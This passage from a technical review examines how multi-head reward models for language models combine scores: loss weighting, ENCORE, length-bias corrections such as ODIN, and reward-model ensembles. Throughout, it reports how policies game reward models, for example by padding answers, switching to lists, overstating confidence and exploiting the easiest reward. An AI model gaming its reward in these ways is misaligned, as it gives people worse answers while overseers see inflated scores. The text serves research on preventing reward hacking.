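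Larger mismatches occur in other fields. *TRACE* (2026) describes a network for heart recordings with one loss between 0.02 and 0.05 and another between 4 and 8, so the second is at least 80 times the first. Peché and colleagues trained tank-battle networks one task at a time, and the losses ranged from 0.0135 for predicting a tank's position to 0.6066 for predicting whether it would deal damage. A large loss doesn't always have a strong influence on training, though. If the outcome can't be predicted any better, the loss stays large but its gradient averages out to almost nothing.

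A developer could avoid the mixture by turning all the marks into comparisons, but this may reduce accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares training on marks with training on comparisons, using HelpSteer2, a dataset that has both. Models trained on the marks did much better, although earlier work on models with about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. The comparisons were at a disadvantage because they left out pairs that annotators couldn't rank, while the marks for such pairs still carry information.

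### Missing and noisy labels

Few datasets have labels for every attribute, so the number of examples for each attribute acts as another, implicit loss weight. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that pooling several datasets weights each one by its share of the examples. If a developer pooled only the largest and smallest of ArmoRM's datasets and trained the backbone too, the largest would have 100 times the influence of the smallest. With 64 examples in each training step, more than half of the steps would include no examples from the smallest.

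Averaging each head's loss over its own labelled examples removes this imbalance, but then a single rare example in a step can count for as much as the other 63 together, even if its label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues average the comparisons and the marked responses separately, so their 40,000 comparisons don't outweigh the 20,000 marked responses just because there are more of them. Sampling the scarce dataset more often is another remedy, but the network may memorise it.

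Random labelling errors shouldn't shift a squared-error head in any particular direction, but they make each training step less reliable. Zeng and colleagues add that hard examples produce larger gradients, so a dataset with many of them influences the model more than its size suggests.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, tested the effects of noisy labels and scarce data on a network with three heads, which label objects, estimate depth and estimate surface orientation in synthetic indoor scenes. With clean labels, the joint network did 3.2% worse on average than separate networks. When they corrupted the labels for all three tasks, the separate networks fell by 17.5% and the joint one by 19.7%, so noise didn't widen the gap. The gap did widen when data was scarce. With only 12 scans of each scene, the separate networks fell by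 2.9% and the joint network by 14.9%. Reward models may have the same problem, because their attribute labels are usually scarce. The noise result is less relevant to them, because a developer is more likely to have one noisy head among clean ones, which the paper didn't test.

### Letting the training set the loss weights

Uncertainty weighting gives each head one extra trainable number, σ, which stands for the noise in its task. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced it in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017). For two heads with losses L₁ and L₂, the total is

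L = L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Each training step adjusts the network and the σs together. A larger σ reduces a head's weight, and the logarithms keep training from making every σ enormous and ignoring the labels. For a fixed loss Lₖ, the total is lowest when σₖ² = Lₖ, so each head gets a weight of 1/(2Lₖ). If a change of units multiplies a head's loss by 625, its weight falls by the same factor, which cancels the hidden weight introduced by the units.

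A head with noisy labels also gets a lower weight, because its loss can't fall very far. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) counts this as an advantage, but it can be a mistake in a reward model. If annotators disagree about safety because the cases are difficult, the method reduces the influence of the head that most needs good features.

GradNorm, from 2018, uses gradients instead of the losses themselves. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) give the algorithm, which repeats these steps throughout training:

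1. Pick a set of shared parameters, usually the last layer before the heads, and measure the length of each head's weighted gradient there.
2. Average the lengths.
3. Compare how far each head's loss has fallen since the start. A head that is behind the others gets a progress ratio r above 1, and one that is ahead gets a ratio below 1.
4. Set each head's target length to the average length times rᵅ, where the developer chooses α.
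5. Adjust the loss weights to bring the lengths closer to their targets, then update the network as usual.

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026) describes a further step that rescales the weights to add up to the number of heads. If two heads have made equal progress and their unweighted gradients have lengths 9 and 1, the weights settle at 0.2 and 1.8, giving both weighted gradients a length of 1.8.

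GradNorm also cancels a change of units, but it can raise the loss weight of a noisy head, which uncertainty weighting would lower. A noisy head's loss soon stops falling, so GradNorm treats the head as behind in training and increases its gradient. Neither method uses information about whether a safety head with disputed labels should get more weight or less.

Random weighting is a useful check on weight-tuning methods. At every step, the training program draws new random weights that sum to one. Every head has the same average weight, so this is equal weighting with extra noise. A method that can't beat it has probably not learned anything useful about the heads.

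### How the methods compare

Guo and colleagues compared a dozen automatic weighting methods against equal weights and against a grid search, in which they retrained the network for each candidate set of weights. NYUD-v2 has four tasks on indoor photographs and PASCAL-Context has five on more varied ones. The figures are average percentage changes relative to separate networks, which are the smaller size in the first two tests and the larger size in the third.

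| Loss weights | NYUD-v2, smaller network | PASCAL-Context, smaller network | NYUD-v2, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −2.93 | −4.04 | −0.22 |
| Grid search | −0.15 | −2.64 | +0.60 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −3.37 | −4.15 | −0.76 |
| GradNorm | −1.95 | −3.38 | +0.58 |
| Random | −3.82 | −6.23 | −0.64 |

Uncertainty weighting did worse than equal weights in all three tests. GradNorm did better than equal weights but never matched the grid search. A newer method, FairGrad, beat the grid search on NYUD-v2 with a score of +0.59 but lost to it on PASCAL-Context with −3.12.

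The grid search found weights of 1, 1, 2 and 50 for NYUD-v2, with the 50 for edge detection. The edge score rose from 67.1 under equal weights to 72.4 under the searched weights, matching a network trained on edges alone. The other three tasks also improved slightly, so a developer could correct the equal weights without making any task worse.

Guo and colleagues then looked for a way to detect such a mistake without a search. The angle between the heads' gradients, which gradient projection tries to correct, was not very informative. The gradients' lengths were more useful, because in the better-performing runs they all converged to a similar value. So they divided each head's loss by the length of its gradient and multiplied all the losses by the length of the summed gradient. This rule scored +0.37 on NYUD-v2 and −2.38 on PASCAL-Context with the smaller network, slightly better than the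 grid search on both. Its average weights for edge detection were 114 and 156, while the grid search had only tried weights up to 50.

By contrast, Peché and colleagues found that keeping the weights equal worked better for their ten heads than adjusting them, even though the losses differed by a factor of 45. Equal weights gave an average score of 0.803 on the yes-or-no predictions, compared with 0.772 for random weights and 0.708 for FAMO, which shifts the weights so that all losses fall at about the same rate. FAMO raised the weights on the numerical predictions and harmed the yes-or-no ones, but it did worse than equal weights on the numerical predictions too.

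For a reward model, the sensible starting point is probably to use equal weights on standardised labels and log each head's gradient norm. An automatic weighting method has to beat this baseline on every head, not just on average.

### MORE and conflicting preferences

Comparisons from different datasets are in the same units, but they can reflect different standards for a good response. Zeng and colleagues designed MORE (multi-objective reward learning) for this case. It trains a single-head reward model on several comparison datasets. Each training step draws pairs from every dataset and computes each dataset's gradient at the reward head. A solver then finds the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted sum of these gradients as short as possible. The model trains on the datasets' Bradley-Terry losses with those weights.

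The shortest weighted sum is the one in which the datasets' conflicting updates cancel as much as possible. For the update directions (3, 0) and (−1, 1) from the earlier example of gradient conflict, the solver would return weights of 0.29 and 0.71, giving a combined step of about (0.18, 0.71). This step has a dot product of 0.53 with each direction, so performance on both datasets improves equally, whereas a plain sum would have made it worse on the second.

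MGDA, an older method, applies the same calculation to heads with different tasks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it scored −7.19 on PASCAL-Context, the worst result of all. Finding the shortest sum gives the most weight to the head with the shortest gradient, and when the tasks differ, that gradient may be short only because of the units of the head's loss. MORE avoids this problem because all its losses are of the same kind.

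### Counting the settings for head weights

With the reward model finished, the developer still has to choose the head weights. Suppose the weights go up in steps of 0.1 and sum to one. Choosing a setting then means sharing out ten tenths among k heads, and the number of ways to do it is

(k + 9)! / ( 10! · (k − 1)! )

That gives 66 settings for three heads, 1,001 for five, and 13,123,110 for 19 heads like ArmoRM's. To judge one setting properly, a developer has to train a policy on it and evaluate the policy's answers. At one training run a day, trying every setting would take more than two months for three heads and about 36,000 years for 19. Even a more efficient search that needs only a few hundred runs is too expensive for most developers.

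Weights that work well for one use may not be the best for another. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) combined only two scores, from separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A helpfulness weight of 0.5 worked best when they sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest combined reward, but 0.6 worked best when they trained a policy on the same two models with PPO. They also had to repeat the training at different strengths of the penalty for straying from the starting model, including nine strengths for equal weights alone.

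### Why accuracy on comparisons is an unsafe substitute

One shortcut is to test the weights on comparisons that the reward model hasn't trained on. A developer can compute all the heads' scores once, then try each new setting with a few multiplications and additions. A developer can also fit the weights directly with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is how ArmoRM's gating network was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on 80,000 comparisons, and their eight-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM on RewardBench, although ArmoRM's gating network had trained on about a million.

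Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, but a policy also learns from how much higher. In the wasp nest example, every safety weight above 0.31 ranks the pest controller first. A test made of pairs like that would give weights of 0.32 and 0.7 the same accuracy, even though they would produce very different rewards for a policy in training.

Zeng and colleagues have direct evidence that the more accurate reward model can produce the worse policy. They compared reward models trained with MORE to models trained on a plain mixture of the same datasets. They used each reward model to score four responses per prompt from Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and trained Alpaca on the highest-scoring response. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies.

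| Reward model | Accuracy, plain mixture | Accuracy, MORE | GPT-4 prefers MORE's policy | GPT-4 prefers the mixture's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 64.79% | 64.32% | 44% | 34% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 66.61% | 65.87% | 45% | 34% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.40% | 72.32% | 45% | 32% |

A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the worse reward model all three times. MORE improved calibration rather than accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when the gap between its scores implies a probability of 0.9. The average difference between the implied probability and the actual success rate was 0.028 for the largest plain model and 0.014 with MORE. The plain models often gave extreme scores, which leave the ranking unchanged but distort the size of the reward. These experiments varied the training of one head, not the weights on several,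 but the same failure can occur with head weights because changing them also changes the score gaps between responses.

A fixed test has another weakness, which is that a policy in training soon writes responses unlike those in the test. The effect of a weak head can also depend on how the developer uses the reward. Zhang and colleagues combined the scores of an ordinary reward model and a separate, weaker model that scored attributes. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on much more data. In PPO training, quality rose steadily along with the combined reward. But when they used the same combination to pick the best of many sampled responses, the results were worse than with the ordinary model alone.

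Some developers have tuned the weights on a public benchmark. Li and colleagues object that this leaks test data into the model, so its score on that benchmark is no longer valid evidence of its quality. They add that weights found this way often work poorly on a new dataset.

### ENCORE and its entropy rule

Li and colleagues propose ENCORE, which sets the head weights with a formula that needs neither a search nor training. Each of its ten heads scores responses on one written safety rule, such as "the response should not stereotype based on race, gender, or sexual orientation". Llama 3 70B scored every response in about 70,000 comparisons from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the heads learned to predict those scores.

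The method relies on the entropy of each rule's marks, a measure of how widely they spread over the possible values:

H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of responses that received mark z. H is zero when every response gets the same mark and highest when all marks are equally common. Li and colleagues also measured each rule's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher mark to the response people preferred.

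Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on data from HH-RLHF, −0.96 on a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and −0.93 on both together, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller judge on 170,000 comparisons (−0.94) and with 20 rules instead of ten (−0.89). Each correlation is based on only 10 or 20 points, one for each rule, but the pattern is consistent.

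ENCORE converts entropy into head weights as follows:

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how severe the penalty is, and Li and colleagues set it to 2 by default, which makes the penalty mild. Three rules with entropies of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 would get weights of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, compared with 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 at a temperature of 0.5. If the judge marks in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible marks and the entropy can't exceed 2.4, so at the default temperature no rule can have more than 3.3 times the weight of another. ENCORE therefore adjusts equal weights only moderately, and it couldn't give one rule ten times the weight of the rest even if the rule deserved it.

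Li and colleagues tested the result on the five safety tasks in RewardBench, with two different Llama backbones of eight billion parameters.

| Head weights | Llama 3.1 backbone | Llama 3 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not tested |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Random, average of three draws | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| One random rule, average of three | 76.4 | 78.1 |

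The best single-score models with the same backbones reached 82.7 and 79.3. On the first backbone, nearly all of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one task, a set of questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the second backbone, random weights scored three points higher than equal weights, so differences of that size can arise by chance. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with ENCORE, so it is unknown whether the gain persists after policy training.

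The paper offers a theorem to explain the pattern: if a rule is "maximally entropic", training the head weights with the Bradley-Terry loss leaves its weight near zero. But the theorem defines such a rule as one that doesn't score the correct response higher than the incorrect one. Any rule like that should get no weight, whatever its entropy. A rule whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has maximum entropy, yet it could still score the better response higher every time. The correlation is therefore a finding about these judges and rules, and may not hold for others.

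The pattern that low entropy goes with high accuracy probably fails for a rule that rarely applies but matters greatly. Suppose a rule against giving instructions for a bioweapon is violated in one of a thousand responses. If 999 responses get a mark of 1 and one gets a 0, the rule's entropy is only about 0.008, but its measured accuracy is very poor because it ties on almost every comparison. ENCORE would still give the rule the highest weight, which seems right. But entropy doesn't measure how much harm a violation would do, so ENCORE would do the same for a rule against writing entirely in capital letters, and would give a low weight to a vital rule whose marks vary widely, perhaps because most prompts involve it to some degree.

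Li and colleagues consider only the extreme case of constant marks. They think a capable judge would rarely produce them, and that if it did, the marks might reflect justified confidence that every response satisfies the rule. This is a fair answer for a rule nobody breaks, but it doesn't help with a rule that a policy may learn to break later.

Even the highest weight may not protect such a rule. If the other nine rules each have an entropy of 1.5, ENCORE gives the bioweapon rule a weight of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. A response that completely breaks the bioweapon rule loses 0.19, but scoring 0.24 higher on each of the other nine offsets that loss.

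### How one head pays for another

A weighted sum always allows a high score on one head to make up for a low score on another. The ratio of two heads' weights determines how much one score must rise to offset a drop in the other, and that amount is the same whether the response is excellent or terrible. Raising the safety weight means that a violation takes larger gains on other heads to offset, but large enough gains still can. It also encourages refusals on prompts where safety was never in doubt.

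Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed a way to limit the trade in 2024. For each prompt and each quality they choose a reference score that counts as good enough. The difference between a response's score and the reference goes through the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

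u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x) )

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements on the different qualities are independent, the product is the probability that the response is good on all of them at once. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses, one good on both qualities and the other excellent on one and mediocre on the other:

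| | Beats the reference on quality A | Beats the reference on quality B | Sum of raw scores | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The two responses have the same plain sum. After the transformation, the balanced response scores 0.6 higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, that is enough for training to multiply its probability relative to the other response by 1.8.

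The log-sigmoid curve is almost a straight line far below the reference and almost flat far above it. Raising a score by one point adds about 0.92 to the reward if the score starts 3 below the reference, but only about 0.03 if it starts 3 above. A policy therefore gains little by pushing a good score higher. But it can still trade one quality for another. If each quality starts at a 50% chance, raising one to 100% would offset a drop to 25% in the other. And when both scores are far below their references, a one-point gain in one offsets a loss of nearly one point in the other, as in a plain sum.

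Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. A response won if a larger reward model, which the policy hadn't trained on, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the best weighted sum, and the advantage grew as the policy moved further from its starting point. In separate tests on single rewards, the transformation also reduced two tricks that policies had learned from the raw scores: formatting answers as lists, and telling people to consult a doctor or other professional.

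The reference scores replace the head weights as the numbers to tune. A lower reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness. For picking the best of many samples, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set each reference to the starting model's median score for that quality. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not the best, but a percentile is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.6.

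The references also have to differ from prompt to prompt. With a fixed reference of zero, the transformation did worse than the raw score, because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero point. To get usable references for helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two more models to predict the average and spread of the scores. They used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The assumption of independent judgements is harder to defend when heads share a backbone, because one flaw in the features can raise several scores together.

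## When several heads share the same error

A response can earn a higher score from every head without getting better at anything the heads measure. The best-documented case is length. People comparing two answers tend to pick the longer one, reward models learn this preference, and policies trained on those models write longer answers. If every head has the same bias, extra heads give little protection. Except for one experiment that adds a fixed rule about length, the evidence on shared errors comes from learned reward models, most of which produce a single score.

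### Five heads with one bias

Suppose five attribute heads mark responses out of 10, and each adds half a point for every 100 words. For a response of L hundred words, head k's score is

sₖ = qₖ + 0.5·L + εₖ

Here qₖ is the mark the response deserves, and εₖ is a random error with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the other heads' errors. Response A has 100 words and deserves a 7 on all five qualities. Response B has 500 words and deserves a 6 on all five. Apart from the random errors, every head gives A 7.5 and B 8.5.

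| Heads averaged | Typical random error of the average | Chance that A wins, no length bias | Chance that A wins, with length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 76% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 94% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Averaging removes the random errors and leaves the bias, so with more heads the worse response wins more reliably.

Tuning the head weights doesn't help either. If the weights wₖ sum to one, the combined reward is

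R = Σ wₖqₖ + 0.5·L + Σ wₖεₖ

and the middle term is the same for every choice of weights. If some heads were less biased than others, a developer could shift weight towards them, but the policy would then learn less about the qualities the other heads measure. Taking the lowest of the five scores fails too, because the extra words raise the lowest score along with the rest.

### ArmoRM's correction

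Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's heads correlate strongly with verbosity. The gating network can't cancel this bias, because its weights are never negative. They therefore corrected each head's score before the gating network combined them, using the verbosity head:

rₖ′ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbosity

They chose each λₖ so that the corrected score had zero Spearman correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of the scores themselves. For example, if the correctness score rises by about 0.4 for each point of verbosity, λ is about 0.4 and the subtraction removes the trend.

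Each λ is fixed and describes the responses in UltraFeedback, but a policy in training soon writes different ones. Suppose it learns to pad its answers with caveats and summaries, and on these answers the correctness score rises by 0.6 per point of verbosity. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.2, so padding raises the reward again. If the score rises by only 0.1, the correction overshoots and the policy gets more reward for leaving things out. The verbosity head also predicts a rating rather than counting words, so the policy may find ways to lengthen a response without raising its verbosity score.

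The correlation can return even on UltraFeedback once the gating network combines the heads. Suppose a corrected head still favours long answers to coding questions and short answers in casual chat, and the two trends cancel over the whole dataset. If the gating network gives this head a large weight for coding and a small one for chat, the combined reward favours long answers to coding questions and hardly penalises them in chat. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the final reward can still correlate with verbosity after the correction. They add that Wang and colleagues published none of the λ values and trained no policy, so the correction's effect on a policy is unknown.

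### Correlation across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues tested a similar correction from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the reward. They applied it to five single-score reward models, which scored 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The figures are average correlations between reward and length, ignoring the sign.

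| | All AlpacaEval responses together | Responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt | Responses to the same GSM8K prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.316 | 0.103 | 0.076 |
| After correction | 0.037 | 0.116 | 0.096 |

The correction reduced the dependence on length across all responses together, but slightly increased it among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones GRPO compares. The two measures can differ when prompts that call for long answers also get higher scores. The fitted curve then includes that difference between prompts, and subtracting it penalises long answers to every prompt. After the correction, among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models favoured shorter ones on AlpacaEval and all five favoured longer ones on GSM8K.

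The damage was small and uneven. On AlpacaEval, the quality of the highest-scoring response out of 64 fell for two models and rose for two. The worst result was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of one model's highest-scoring responses fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't run this test on ArmoRM, but ArmoRM's correction also sets a correlation over a whole dataset to zero, so it could fail in the same way.

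They also prove that no score computed on a fixed dataset can show whether such a correction works. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and harm another, and the dataset looks identical in both cases.

### ODIN and the discarded head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, remove length during the training of the reward model instead of afterwards. Their model has two heads on a trainable backbone, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training minimises three losses together:

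1. The Bradley-Terry loss on the sum r_Q + r_L, so that the two heads jointly explain which response people preferred.
2. A length loss, |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length), which pushes the quality head's correlation with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) towards zero and the length head's towards one.
3. An orthogonality loss, |w_Q · w_L|, which pushes the dot product of the two heads' coefficients towards zero, so that they rely on different directions in the features.

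A network could satisfy the last two losses just by setting all the quality head's coefficients to zero, so Chen and colleagues fix the overall size of the coefficients. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. During reward model training, the length head captures the preference for long answers, which the Bradley-Terry loss would otherwise push into the quality head.

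ODIN was built on the chat model Vicuna-7B and trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On test data, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN's quality head. ODIN's accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

The quality head's accuracy is uneven when the test pairs are split by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. It matched their preference in 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer response, but in only 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer response in 66% of all pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and the quality head in about 73%. So the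 quality head still scores the longer response higher more often than people prefer it, although its correlation with length over the whole test set is almost zero. ODIN computes that correlation over batches that mix prompts, so this could be the same gap that Lamparth and colleagues found in the later correction.

Policies trained with ODIN did improve. Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with Vicuna's. GPT-4's judgments can also favor long answers, so the researchers compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies beat the best policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model had more tuning and an explicit length penalty. Eight college students who compared answers from policies matched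 for length also preferred ODIN's.

The method requires a label for whatever it removes. Length is easy to count, but a developer who wanted to remove flattery would need a reliable measure of it. Length also sometimes carries information. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which separating length from quality with two heads lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

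### Newer corrections

Length bias persists despite these methods. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that the lowest correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, among the methods it compares, was 0.468. *CoLD* (2025) finds the bias in process reward models for mathematics. It combines a length penalty with a learned estimate of the bias, and reports improvements in choosing among candidate solutions and in reinforcement learning.

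Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five single-score models on pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. Each pair had a wrong answer and a right one, and the right one was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An unbiased model should prefer the right answer equally often in both cases. An older, DeBERTa-based model chose the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers curating the training data to remove the bias toward long answers.

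Their own correction works on the features. They average the features of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from the features f of every response:

f′ = f − (p·f) p

Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the average correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The models' accuracy in picking GSM8K answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues tested only models with one score, but the method looks well suited to several heads. The heads share features, so one projection would remove the direction for all of them, whereas ArmoRM needs a separate λ for each head.

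The same approach failed on flattery. Removing the direction for agreeing with the user made the models less likely to agree with users who were wrong, but also with users who were right.

Correcting one shared error also leaves the policy free to exploit the others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a learned reward minus a fixed penalty for each token, using four random seeds per setting.

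| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 80% | 84% |

Reward models tend to favour confident answers, and expressions of doubt take up tokens. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed the policy from one bias to another. The fall in accuracy is clear, but their explanation is less certain because stated confidence rose by only four points and they didn't test whether the policy gained reward from sounding more confident.

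Biases may also be hard to separate inside the network. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that responses exploiting length and responses exploiting flattery occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's feature space. Training a policy to exploit one bias also made it exploit the other more.

### Disagreement as a warning

When the heads in an ensemble disagree about a response, a cautious developer can use the lowest score as the reward. If three heads give 2.1, 1.9 and −0.5, the reward is −0.5. A policy then gains from a response only if the response raises every head's score.

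For this to work, the heads' scores must be comparable, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so one head's scores might all be lower than the others'. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's summed scores to keep the scores centred on zero.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the members of an ensemble can share a backbone. It compared three linear heads on one backbone with three separate reward models, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward in each case. The reward models and the policy were 1.3-billion-parameter OPT language models, and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model served as the "gold" judge of true quality. In long PPO training on a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, the usual sign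 of reward hacking. The shared-backbone heads avoided much of this fall and reached about the same gold score as the three separate models. They also needed one pass through the training data instead of three, and much less memory.

Eisenstein and colleagues used a more varied set of ensembles. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 separate networks, rather than heads, for each task and size. One kind of ensemble had five members from the same pretraining run, and the other had one member from each run.

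All 25 models did about equally well on ordinary test data but disagreed when choosing among many responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. Models from separate runs evidently made more varied errors, and ensembles of them gave more protection. The next figures are for policies trained as chat assistants with the smallest reward models and scored by a much larger one. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

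| Reward | Score with the stronger penalty | Score with the weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five, separate pretraining runs | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The ensembles helped, but even the best one lost quality under the weaker penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies wrote. In the assistant's preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble from separate runs, about half the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was overall quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few mistakes. The ensemble members shared the same preferences, so there was no disagreement between them to reveal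 the problem.

### How the two findings fit together

Ahmed and colleagues compared shared-backbone heads with a weak kind of ensemble. Their three separate models presumably all started from the same pretrained OPT network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members share a pretraining run protect less against reward hacking. The experiment therefore suggests that shared-backbone heads do nearly as well as that kind of ensemble, but it doesn't show that they could replace models from separate pretraining runs.

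The two studies also measured different things. The gold judge was another OPT model, so if it shared the smaller models' bias toward long answers or lists, it would have given those answers higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors by counting lists, words and numbers in the policies' output. In the five-head example, an ensemble can reduce the random errors εₖ and raise the gold score while the common bias 0.5·L remains.

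Linear heads all miss a bias like this because of how they learn. Each Bradley-Terry training step changes a head's coefficients along the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. If the backbone stays fixed, the coefficients keep their random starting values in any direction where the training responses never differ. The heads will therefore disagree about a response with unusual features in such a direction, which is a useful warning. But length differs in nearly every training pair, so all the heads learn roughly the same coefficient for it and give a high score to a response much longer than any in the data. Ahmed and colleagues also trained the backbone, so the argument applies only approximately to their model.

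Gleave and Irving (2022) put several heads on one backbone for a summarisation task and found that disagreement between the heads was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues, who cite this earlier test, suggest that disagreement was more informative in their own work because their data was more open-ended.

Another way to save computation is to average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained network and merged them into a single model. A policy trained on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues argue that ordinary ensembles memorise wrong labels, while merging keeps what the runs have in common and dilutes what each memorised separately. Merging should therefore help with scattered labelling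 mistakes, but by the same reasoning it would keep a length bias that every run has learned.

Models can share errors even when they don't share a backbone. Fein and colleagues tested five models in 2026 from three developers, built on four different base networks, though three of the models share a training recipe. Their length biases point in different directions, so averaging their scores might cancel part of that error. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. All five also sided with users' mistakes between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

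## Why a policy drifts toward the easiest head

A policy trained on a combined reward can get worse at its main task even if every head is accurate, because some rewards are much easier to earn than others. For example, a language model can keep its answers short from the start of training, but solving a competition problem takes a long chain of correct steps. Four properties of combined rewards, some specific to GRPO, turn this difference into a drift towards the easier reward. The arguments are mathematical and apply to both learned heads and fixed rules, but most of the supporting experiments used fixed rules.

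### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose three yes-or-no channels score answers to mathematics problems for correctness, format and length. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores [1, 0, 0], and a wrong answer that is well formatted but too long scores [0, 1, 0]. With equal weights, both add up to 1, so GRPO, which uses only the sum, gives them the same advantage. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this profile aliasing. Unequal weights separate these two answers but create other ties. If correctness counts double, [1, 0, 0] ties with [0, 1, 1], a wrong answer that is well formatted and short.

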